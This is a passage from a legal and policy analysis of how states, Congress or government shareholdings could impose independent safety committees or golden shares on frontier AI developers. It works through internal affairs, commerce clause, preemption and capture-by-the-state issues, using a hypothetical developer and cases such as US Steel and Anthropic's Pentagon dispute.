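Section 2115 would not help much with AI developers. It exempts companies listed on the main stock exchanges, as Anthropic now is, and a private developer with investors around the world could easily have too few shareholders in California for it to apply. SB 826 and AB 979 based coverage only on where a company had its main offices. A safety committee law could do the same, though a developer could then avoid it by moving its headquarters out of the state. OpenAI has promised California's attorney general that it will stay.

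### A constitutional rule or a custom?

The Delaware court based its decision on a choice-of-law rule, which determines which state's law applies to a dispute, and on the US Constitution. It held that directors have a due process right to know which law governs them, and that a state has no interest in regulating the internal affairs of another state's companies.

This distinction would probably determine whether courts upheld a California law requiring safety committees. The legislature can tell California courts to ignore a choice-of-law rule, but it can't override the Constitution.

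The US Supreme Court has never made the internal affairs doctrine a constitutional rule, according to *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a student note in the Harvard Law Review. Some state courts treat the doctrine as a presumption. In *Eccles v. Shamrock Capital Advisors* (2024), the founders and other shareholders of the betting company FanDuel accused its directors of underpricing a merger. FanDuel was based in New York but incorporated in Scotland. New York's highest court applied Scottish law, partly because only 10 to 15% of FanDuel's revenue came from New York customers. But the court said New York law could apply if the place of incorporation had a minimal interest in the matter and New York had a dominant one.

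California would struggle to pass that test with OpenAI or Anthropic. Their leaders and many of their researchers work in San Francisco, but most of their customers live elsewhere, and Delaware has more than a minimal interest in a trillion-dollar company. California's courts may be more willing to uphold their own state's laws. In 1982 a California court required a Utah corporation that did nearly all its business in California to follow California's rules for electing directors. *The Internal Affairs Doctrine*, a practitioner's article on JD Supra, doubts that California's courts would follow Delaware's decision.

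Litigation over the board quotas could have settled whether California can regulate a Delaware company's board. The group that challenged AB 979 in federal court argued that the law violated the internal affairs doctrine, and the judge dismissed that claim at an early hearing. His later opinion gives no reason for the dismissal, so the ruling is only slight evidence that California has this power.

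### A safety committee at Tarn

Suppose Tarn is headquartered in San Francisco and California adopts the model statute for a safety committee. Some of the statute's provisions would be consistent with Delaware law, and others would contradict it.

| What California requires | Could Tarn obey Delaware law too? | Internal affairs objection |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent directors with expertise in AI safety | Yes, because a charter or bylaw can set qualifications for directors | Moderate |
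| Employees elect one member | Only if shareholders agree to create a special share for employees | Strong |
| A regulator picks one member | Only through another special share, or if shareholders elect the regulator's choice | Strong |
| Only a court can remove a member | Probably not, because a majority of shareholders can usually remove a director | Very strong |
| The committee can stop a release | Yes, if the charter gives it that power | Moderate |
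| Engineers report incidents, and the company may not punish them | Yes | Weak |

The provisions that would protect the committee from Tarn's founder are the most open to challenge. If legislators left them out to be certain the law would survive, they might end up with three well-qualified directors whom the founder could still dismiss.

If the founder removed a member, a Delaware court could uphold the removal while a California regulator fined Tarn for the empty seat. Tarn could not settle this by suing California in Delaware, because states are immune from private lawsuits in one another's courts. The directors might have to wait years for a federal court to decide which state's law they must follow.

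Careful drafting could avoid some of these conflicts. VantagePoint argued that section 2115 only added to shareholders' rights under Delaware law. The Delaware trial court rejected this argument partly because the section applies "to the exclusion of" the home state's law, a phrase that California repeated in both board quotas. A safety committee law could instead require Tarn to use whatever powers Delaware law gives it, for example by proposing a charter amendment that protects the committee's members. But shareholders might vote the amendment down, and the founder has 40% of the votes.

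### The burden on other states

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, a principle called the dormant commerce clause. Three Supreme Court cases show how it might apply to a state law requiring a safety committee.

In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Court struck down an Illinois law on takeover bids. The law could apply to a company incorporated in another state if Illinois residents held 10% of the shares. The Court decided that the burden on takeovers across the country outweighed the benefit to Illinois. It also held that a takeover bid was not an internal affair, because it involved shareholders selling their shares to an outsider.

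In *CTS v. Dynamics* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a similar Indiana law that applied to Indiana's own corporations. It reasoned that no company would face conflicting rules as long as each state regulated voting rights only in companies it had created. A California law that gave Tarn's employees a vote for a director would exceed that limit.

*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) was more favorable to California, which had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork came from other states, so farmers there would bear most of the cost. The Court upheld the ban, saying that no general rule forbids state laws with large effects elsewhere. The producers had conceded that the ban treated farmers from every state alike.

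*Dormancy and Delaware* concludes that the Illinois law from the *MITE* case would probably survive today. It also predicts that courts would uphold a hypothetical California law setting job qualifications for the directors of companies based in the state, which is close to the first row of the table. The note may be too optimistic, because six of the nine justices in the pork case were willing to keep weighing a law's burdens against its local benefits, even where the law did not discriminate.

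At Tarn, three directors and their staff would cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. The veto would be harder to defend, since a committee created by California could keep a model from customers in all 50 states. It would be much harder to defend if a second state required its own committee, with different members and another veto. Texas legislators have already proposed rules on shareholder votes for companies that have their headquarters in Texas or trade on its stock exchange, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. Texas may be able to forbid a safety committee at SpaceX if California can require one at Tarn.

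California could also copy its pork law more directly by banning the sale of access to a frontier model in the state unless the developer has a safety committee. The ban would reach xAI through its Texas parent, and a developer could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. But the pork law regulated how farmers made a product, and a judge might see who sits on a board as too remote from what a customer in California buys.

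### Forced speech and lost votes

A developer could also argue that the law violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. That argument would apply to publishing a committee's reasons for a veto, which is speech, but not to creating the committee. California has had mixed results in defending disclosure laws. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because this made them give opinions on controversial subjects. In August 2025 a federal trial judge refused to suspend two laws on climate disclosure, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*. The Ninth Circuit suspended one of them that November while it considered an appeal.

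Tarn would therefore have a weak case against a rule that made it report facts, such as the number of releases the committee delayed or the computing power each project used. It would have a better case against a law that made it publish its views on whether AI might cause human extinction. Sending the committee's reasons to a regulator in confidence would reduce the risk of a successful challenge but might not remove it. Tarn could also argue that a model is speech and that the veto is a kind of censorship. Courts have sometimes protected software code as speech, but a rule against releasing a model that can help make a weapon is aimed at what the model does.

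The founder might also claim that California had taken property without paying for it. A share's vote is part of its value, and the model statute would stop the founder from choosing three of Tarn's nine directors. When a regulation reduces the value of property without seizing it, courts consider how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took. The founder would keep every share, all the profits and a strong influence over the other six seats, so the claim would probably fail. It would be stronger if the state suspended all the founder's votes without a finding of misconduct.

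Trade secrets are also property, so Tarn could have a serious claim if the law made it hand its weights or training methods to an outside auditor who could reveal them. Letting the committee's own staff inspect them inside the company would largely avoid this problem.

### Regulating conduct, licenses and contracts

California could regulate what the company does instead of regulating its board. The internal affairs doctrine doesn't cover a company's dealings with outsiders, and courts have long let states regulate the safety of businesses operating within their borders. A law could forbid Tarn to release a model or use it internally until a qualified safety officer had signed a statement about its risks. States already require every pharmacy to have a licensed pharmacist in charge, and this isn't generally seen as interfering with the pharmacy's board.

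Employment law could protect that officer. In 2012 a California appeals court applied California law to a chief executive's claim that his company, a Delaware corporation, had forced him out for raising concerns about possible wrongdoing. The court reasoned that such retaliation went beyond internal governance. A safety officer at Tarn could presumably make the same argument. The officer would still be weaker than a director, because the founder could exclude them from meetings or give them nothing to do.

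A license would be a stronger tool. California could require one for training the most capable models and make an independent committee a condition of getting it, much as states set conditions for insurers. But the internal affairs and commerce objections would remain, and a developer could avoid the requirement by training its models in Nevada.

California has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. The commerce clause generally lets a state choose its own suppliers, so California could buy AI only from developers with safety committees. The Supreme Court has stopped states from using their purchases to regulate conduct unrelated to the contract, so the committees would need some connection to the services California was buying. The bigger weakness is that state contracts are worth too little to give California much leverage. Anthropic managed without the Pentagon's business, and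 few developers would let a state government redesign their boards to win a contract for office software. Charity law gave California much more leverage over OpenAI, but no other frontier developer is controlled by a charity.

### Asking Delaware

Delaware could impose the whole model statute on its own corporations without any objection under the internal affairs doctrine. A single amendment would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet.

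Delaware has strong reasons not to impose such a mandate. About 28% of the state's net revenue in 2022 came from incorporating companies, according to *Dormancy and Delaware*, and a council of corporate lawyers writes most changes to its corporate law. Large companies once favored New Jersey, but many left after it tightened its rules in 1913, and Delaware took its place. Delaware's legislators have already loosened the law for controlling shareholders to discourage departures, and would presumably hesitate to give companies another reason to leave.

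Requiring a safety committee would be a smaller burden than New Jersey's rules, since it would affect only a handful of companies. But those companies are among the most valuable in the world, and their founders could often approve a move to Nevada themselves. Delaware might be more willing to act if California and other large states applied the same requirement to developers incorporated elsewhere, because founders would then gain very little by leaving Delaware.

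### What Congress could do

A federal statute would override the internal affairs doctrine and apply in every state. Federal agencies can't impose such a rule on their own authority, as a court made clear when it struck down the SEC's rule on shareholder votes. But Congress has required board committees before.

The closest precedent is section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002), the source of the independent audit committees at listed companies. Committee members must be directors, and the company can't pay them for anything except serving on the board and its committees. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor, who reports directly to it. It must let employees raise accounting concerns anonymously, and it can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense.

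Most of this would work for a safety committee if Congress replaced the financial auditor with an outside model evaluator. Companies controlled by their founders would not be exempt, because Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies does not cover audit committees.

The audit committee rule has two gaps that would matter at an AI developer. It applies only to listed companies, so it would not have covered Anthropic until November 2026. It also doesn't change the ordinary rules for electing and removing directors, so Tarn's founder couldn't appoint an employee to the committee but could replace an independent director who asked too many questions with a more compliant one.

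Senator Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would have closed the first gap. Every large company, listed or private, would have needed a charter from a new office in the Commerce Department. The charter would have required directors to consider employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Its rules on employee directors and political spending would have applied to a company wherever it was incorporated, so a company could not have escaped them by moving from Delaware to Texas. State attorneys general could have asked the office to revoke the charter of a company that repeatedly and seriously broke the law.

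The bill never passed, and its scope made it easy to attack, because it would have changed even the boards of supermarkets and airlines. A federal charter for the five or so largest AI developers would be a much smaller step, but it would let the Commerce Department end a company's legal existence. An administration could use that power to threaten a developer that refused it a favor, so a court should decide whether to dissolve a company, rather than an official.

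### Federal preemption in late 2026

Congress could also prevent California from acting at all. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or "preempts", state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can preempt state rules on a subject even if it enacts few rules to replace them.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not preempted state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding, but the order could not repeal a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has opposed each federal attempt at preemption since the order and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

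On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the most ambitious attempt in Congress to block state AI laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats opposed it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, might leave a state rule about board seats in place.

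The November midterm elections changed the prospects for new legislation more than they changed existing law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

A California safety committee requirement could therefore survive every court challenge, and Congress could still preempt it as part of a deal on a federal bill. The state law's wording might affect that risk. A statute that applied only to frontier developers would look like a law on AI development, which the June draft would have blocked. A general rule requiring an independent safety committee at any company doing exceptionally dangerous work would be harder to preempt, but it would also bring chemical makers and biotechnology companies into the dispute.

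## Golden shares and the risk of capture by the state

Many of the checks considered so far give officials some power over an AI developer. Officials could approve its directors or new owners, for example, or suspend its models, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. A government can also hold a share in the company. A golden share carries special powers, such as vetoes or a board seat, regardless of how much of the company it represents. The US government got its first golden share in 2025, from a steelmaker. A year later, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both proposing public stakes in AI developers.

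### The president's share in US Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel in December 2023. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025 under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which authorizes CFIUS reviews of foreign investment. President Trump reopened the case that spring. His June 13 order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, kept the ban unless the companies signed a national security agreement that closely followed a draft the government had sent them that day. They signed, and the government received one share of "Class G" preferred stock, which has no claim on profits.

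US Steel's charter lists the decisions that now need written consent, and Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) reproduces most of them. Without that consent, the company can't move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, cut or delay the investment Nippon promised, buy a competing American business, amend the charter, or let average spot prices fall below 85% of a market benchmark over six months. Any act that needs consent is void without it. According to S&P Global (2025), the ban on closing, idling or selling plants lasts until June 2027 for Granite City Works in Illinois and until June 2035 for the others, with an exception for temporary shutdowns.

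The charter gives these powers to Donald Trump by name. While he is president, consent must come from him or someone he designates. Under any other president, it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House responded in a statement carried by Spotlight PA (2025) that the share belongs to "whoever the president is", but the charter does not provide for that. The difference may matter little in practice, because both departments answer to the president. Still, a decision that has to go through two departments leaves more of a record than one a president can make alone.

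In November 2025, Trump named a senior Commerce official as his designee and a Commerce lawyer as the government's director at U.S. Steel (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). The companies had said this director would be independent, but both appointees keep their roles only while the government employs them, unless Trump decides otherwise.

One useful protection in US Steel's charter bars anyone connected with Ancora, an investment firm that had tried to replace the company's management, from acting as Trump's designee. An AI developer would want the same protection against its competitors, since Elon Musk worked in the White House in 2025 while running xAI.

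### How a veto became an order

The government used its new power within three months. In September 2025, US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at Granite City, but promised not to lay off the roughly 800 workers or cut their pay. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that Trump would invoke the golden share. US Steel reversed its decision and said it would supply the plant "indefinitely", according to the Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025).

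*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a legal analysis in the Harvard Law Review that defends the golden share, treats this as an exercise of the veto, but the White House itself described it as a threat to use the veto. A formal veto would at least have produced a document, but US Steel refused to discuss its conversations with the administration. The national security agreement is also unpublished, although the companies have disclosed parts of it.

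A veto over closing a plant amounts to a power to order that it stay open, even though a veto is supposed to be weaker than a power to give orders. One clause in the charter goes further and forbids US Steel to ignore the two departments' recommendations on "Trade Actions" without consent, which makes them close to binding.

At Tarn, similar vetoes could produce some very different results.

| Decision that needs consent at US Steel | Equivalent at Tarn | What an official could do with the veto |
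|---|---|---|
| Closing or idling a plant | Withdrawing a model, or ending a government contract | Make Tarn keep supplying a model it considers unsafe |
| Reducing promised investment | Slowing the construction of data centers | Insist on construction in a politically important state |
| Buying a US competitor | Buying a smaller AI developer | Approve the purchase in return for a favor |
| Cutting prices sharply | Offering a model cheaply or free | Protect a competitor that supports the administration |
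| Amending the charter | Deleting the ban on spying | Stop investors from removing the ban |

Only the veto over charter amendments would clearly help prevent capture. It would have stopped the funds that wanted Tarn to sell surveillance software. The veto over withdrawing a model could do the most harm, because it would let an official keep a surveillance project going after Tarn's directors decided to end it.

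An official with several vetoes can also offer consent on one matter in exchange for compliance on another. Tarn might agree to compile files on the ruling party's opponents because it needs consent for an unrelated purchase. This bargain would never appear in the record as a veto.

### Intel's passive stake and China's 1% shares

The government took a different kind of stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. It converted grants under the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidizes American chip factories, into 9.9% of Intel's stock at $20.47 a share, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Intel announced that the government would have no board seat or special right to information. The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

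That agreement limits what officials can do with the stock, but it also strengthens management. If other shareholders tried to replace Intel's directors, the board could generally expect to start with nearly a tenth of the votes. The government has no board seat, but Trump did not need one to influence the company. About two weeks before the deal, he publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Tan kept the job after meeting him. The government's stake then gave Trump another reason to use his influence over Intel.

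China has shown that a government can gain influence over a company with very little stock if its shares carry special powers. Its leaders proposed "special management shares" for state media companies in 2013 and later extended them to private technology companies. In 2020, a state-backed investor bought 1% of a subsidiary of Weibo, a social network. The stake gave the investor a director who could veto certain content decisions and some future fundraising. The following year, another state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of the three seats on its board. According to Techdirt, TikTok has suggested that this stake affects only ByteDance's business inside China.

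A chatbot's answers are also content, so if a government official at an American developer had the veto that China has at Weibo, the official could block a change that made the model more critical of the government. Even without these shares, China can shut down a platform, cancel a stock market listing or detain an executive. The shares let officials intervene earlier and more quietly, before the company has published anything.

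### The European test for a government's special powers

European governments kept golden shares in many of the companies they privatized in the 1980s and 1990s. From 2002 the EU's Court of Justice struck down most of the golden shares it reviewed, because they restricted the free movement of capital by discouraging investors from other member states. The court accepted that a government could have a good reason for such powers, such as keeping energy supplies running in a crisis. But the powers had to be proportionate to that aim, and companies had to know in advance when officials could use them and be able to challenge their use in court.

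Two judgments from the same day in June 2002 show the limits the court set on golden shares. France had reserved the right to approve large shareholdings in the oil company Elf Aquitaine and to oppose the sale of certain assets. The court accepted that securing oil supplies was a legitimate aim, but the French rules didn't specify when the government could use these powers. As a result, investors couldn't predict its decisions and judges had little basis for reviewing them.

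Belgium won its case over golden shares in two gas companies. The companies had to notify the energy minister before selling strategic assets such as pipelines, but they did not need permission in advance. The minister had 21 days to object, could do so only to protect energy policy, and had to give formal reasons. A court could overrule the minister.

US Steel's golden share would probably fail this test. Protecting steel production could count as a legitimate aim, but the charter sets no criteria or deadline for Trump's decisions to grant or refuse consent, and it doesn't require him to explain them. The Harvard analysis treats this flexibility as an advantage because it lets the company and the government discuss each decision instead of following a fixed rule. That is reasonable for steel, where market conditions change over decades, but the same flexibility would make it easier for an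 official to use the share to demand something unrelated to steel.

American courts provide less protection than European ones. Under section 721, no court can review the president's finding that a foreign purchase threatens national security. But in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington required the government to tell a company about its decision, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. These procedural rights would not stop a president from refusing consent for a bad reason.

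Section 721 applies only to foreign investment, so the US government couldn't use it to demand a golden share from a developer that had no foreign investor. But if Tarn accepted 15% of its capital from a foreign state, officials might be able to demand a golden share as a condition of approving the deal. A review designed to prevent capture by a foreign government could then help the US government capture the company.

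### Sanders's 50% and OpenAI's 5%

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, would tax any company with more than $200 million in annual revenue from large AI models, data centers, AI hardware or advanced robotics. The company would pay by issuing enough new shares for a public fund to own 50% of the total. A company with 10 billion shares would issue another 10 billion, halving every existing owner's percentage. Whenever it later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund the same number. A company with other businesses would first have to separate them from its AI business.

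Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by Senate and House leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, could not own stock in the companies concerned, and would have to publish their votes every quarter.

The bill requires the commission to elect as many directors as its shares allow. At Tarn, the founder's share of the votes would fall from 40% to 20%, the other shareholders would have 30%, and the fund would have 50%. If even one of the other shareholders missed the annual meeting, the fund could fill every seat on the board. Its directors could put worker welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and financial solvency ahead of the company's financial interests, and nobody could sue them for doing so.

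The bill is intended to limit the power of Anthropic's founders, but it would apparently also weaken the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which already limits that power. The fund must receive half of every class of stock, and the trust has the only Class T share. Anthropic would apparently have to create a second one for the fund, so the trust could no longer choose its directors without the fund's agreement.

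Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion. An annual payment of 5% would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. It is unclear where the cash would come from. The fund could not sell its stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. The bill was still in committee in August, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026).

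OpenAI's plan is much smaller and vaguer. Sam Altman reportedly proposed that each leading American developer give 5% of its stock to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil revenue. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, described the talks as early and conceptual. No other developer had said it would take part, and the report did not specify whether the shares would carry voting rights.

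Trump's own plan had even less detail. On June 5, he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public" (SiliconANGLE, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, 2026) and that he would probably meet the big developers the following week. Parekh notes that Congress would at least have to create a fund, choose an agency to hold the stock and decide how to spend the proceeds.

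### The case for public ownership

People who could lose their jobs, privacy or safety because of AI have no vote at the companies that build it. Sanders argues that they should, because developers trained their models on the public's writing, art and code. He says the fund would give the public "the ability to stand up and say no". The fund would also be a far stronger check on a founder than a risk committee, because it could dismiss the chief executive.

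The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose work inspired the bill, proposed a tax paid in stock with more limited governance rights. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah argues that their proposal does not go far enough. He thinks the government should own shares mainly to regulate the companies, since AI companies rarely pay dividends and the revenue is uncertain. He would give the government a golden share in each leading developer, much as earlier reformers treated railways and power companies as public utilities.

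Avi-Yonah also notes that if an AI model caused a disaster, voters might blame the government for not using its shares to prevent it. Fear of blame could make officials more careful, but it could equally make them hide what they knew.

### The objections

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the most direct objection on the morning of June 5, a few hours before Trump said a partnership with AI companies would be "a beautiful thing." Sacks wrote that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and might leave America with a Chinese-style social credit system even if it won the AI race (quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*).

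The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the government being both owner and regulator. In *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) argue that an agency might hesitate to enforce a rule that would reduce the value of the public's stock. This problem exists even if the stock carries no voting rights. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5% public stake would lose about $4.3 billion, and the government would face complaints that it was making citizens poorer.

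They also argue that taking half of a company's stock without payment would violate the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. Calling the taking a tax might not make it constitutional. And they worry that officials could use a stake in the company to control what a chatbot tells its users, or to obtain user data that would otherwise require a warrant.

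R Street, another think tank that favors free markets, bases its case on European experience. At Airbus, French and German leaders negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs after delays to the A380 airliner. In 2015 the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%, so it could block a shareholder resolution that would have preserved one vote per share. R Street calls this a weaponized golden share, but France used ordinary shares. That makes the example more worrying, because France defeated the board without a special veto.

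These cases show that governments interfere, but they are weaker evidence that interference always ruins a company, since Airbus became Boeing's equal. Slower innovation is also a secondary concern when the question is capture. Deutsche Telekom's slow rollout of broadband, R Street's third case, did not help anyone hold on to power.

The most important objection concerning capture is that government ownership would concentrate control of the industry. Parekh points out that government directors at competing developers would all represent the same owner. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from coordinating competitors, but its seven members would still vote half the stock of every large developer. Someone who wanted to control the industry now would have to win over several founders, boards and groups of employees, while under the bill it might be enough to win over four commissioners.

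### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can put pressure on a developer without holding a share in it. In late June 2026, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lutnick had reportedly warned Altman not to release it without approval.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best-documented case. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Huddleston and DeHaven note that the Pentagon could have canceled the contract and found another supplier instead. The designation was a heavier penalty because it also discouraged other contractors from using Claude in their work for the government.

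Two courts reached opposite conclusions about two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under different laws, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

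That argument could apply to nearly any developer, because a company that can update its model can also change what the model refuses. On this view, being able to maintain a safeguard is a reason for suspicion.

Suppose three of Anthropic's seven directors had needed the Pentagon's approval, like the outside directors at foreign-owned defense contractors. They might have helped the company in one respect, because retired admirals and intelligence officials could have vouched for its security controls, making it harder to portray Anthropic as a danger to the military.

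On the main question, though, these directors would probably have made the Pentagon's pressure harder to resist, since their duty to the national interest could have led them to side with it. They would have needed only one more vote to drop the restrictions. They would also have seen the company's estimate of how long it could manage without government business, and even an honest director might have let that slip to a former colleague. Anthropic's actual board was free of that influence, and the company held out.

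Approved directors could make resistance easier if someone other than the Pentagon chose them and they had a narrower duty that included refusing domestic surveillance. Even then, the Pentagon could have issued the designation.

### Why the president can remove the guardians

Legislators have often tried to protect an agency from political pressure by letting the president dismiss its leaders only for serious failings. Sanders's bill does this for its seven commissioners, who could lose their jobs only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

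On June 29, 2026, eleven days after he introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down the same protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, which overruled a 1935 precedent, six of the nine justices held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

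The same day, the court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition". A new AI commission would have no such tradition, so legislators can't make it independent simply by copying the Federal Reserve's long terms.

Sanders's commission might argue that it differs from the Federal Trade Commission because it would vote shares rather than issue rules and prosecute companies. This argument could succeed, because the court didn't define the limits of executive power. But the commission would sit inside the Treasury and carry out a law against unwilling companies, so it would be reckless to design it on the assumption that a president could not dismiss its members. A president who could dismiss them would have great influence over half the votes at every major American AI developer.

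The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also limit presidential control by requiring a quorum of commissioners, or more than a simple majority, to act. With seven commissioners and at most four from one party, a five-vote rule would require support from a commissioner outside the president's party. If the president dismissed the other three, the remaining four would be too few to act.

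The effect of a paralyzed commission depends on whether companies can act without its decision. If they can act unless it vetoes them, a president can't use the paralyzed commission against a developer, but it can't supervise a reckless founder either. If they need its consent, they can't act while it is paralyzed, and a president could paralyze it deliberately. The law should therefore let a company proceed when the deadline passes without a valid decision.

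### Limiting what a government can do with its share

Appointment by several bodies works only if one person can't dismiss all the appointees. Since *Slaughter*, some of them must therefore come from outside the federal executive. No president can fire the attorneys general of California and Delaware, which is an underrated strength of their agreements with OpenAI. Congress can't choose the appointees itself, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that it may not appoint officials who enforce the law.

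A golden share in Tarn could instead require two of three parties to agree before anyone used it: a federal regulator, a panel of state attorneys general from both parties, and a representative elected by Tarn's employees. A court might object that people who aren't federal officers were exercising federal power. Writing the share's rights into Tarn's charter as ordinary shareholder rights would weaken that objection but might not defeat it. The arrangement would also be slow, and the parties could still agree on a bad decision.

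The share should let its holders block certain decisions but never order the company to act, and Granite City shows that these powers need careful wording. Tarn's holders could block the removal of the ban on spying, a sale of control, or a transfer of the model's weights abroad. The charter should state that they have no say over withdrawing a model, adding a safeguard, refusing a customer or ending a contract. A company may need to do these things to resist a government, so a veto over any of them would work as an order to cooperate.

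Requiring the holders of a golden share to publish their reasons for using it would expose some abuses. They could have 21 days to object, as in Belgium, and would have to identify which of the listed grounds applied. If the reasons were classified, a judge could read them in private. None of this would prevent officials from threatening to use the share, which is how the US Steel share has worked so far. The law should therefore also require the company to report any such threat, and should make the report public within, say, 30 days. Companies will be tempted to keep quiet, as US Steel did, because they have to keep dealing with the same officials. Protecting employees who disclose a threat would help.

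Court review is most useful when it is quick. More than six months passed between Anthropic's designation and the appeals court's ruling, long enough for an AI model to become outdated. A single court should hear all disputes about the share, to avoid contradictory rulings like those in Anthropic's case. A veto should lapse unless that court confirms it within 60 days. The court would also need the power to examine whether a claimed threat to national security was real, which section 721 denies to judges. Even with that power, this safeguard would be weaker than it looks, because judges tend to defer to the government on security.

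Politicians are unlikely to give up a popular power. When US Steel backed down over Granite City, the local congresswoman, a Democrat, celebrated "a huge, hard-fought win", as Transport Topics reports. US Steel's golden share has no end date, though some of its restrictions expire. A share in an AI developer should end automatically unless Congress votes to renew it. Each renewal would give politicians an opportunity to demand favors, so renewals should not be too frequent. One reasonable date is six months after the next presidential inauguration, because a president who obtained the share could not count on still being in office then.
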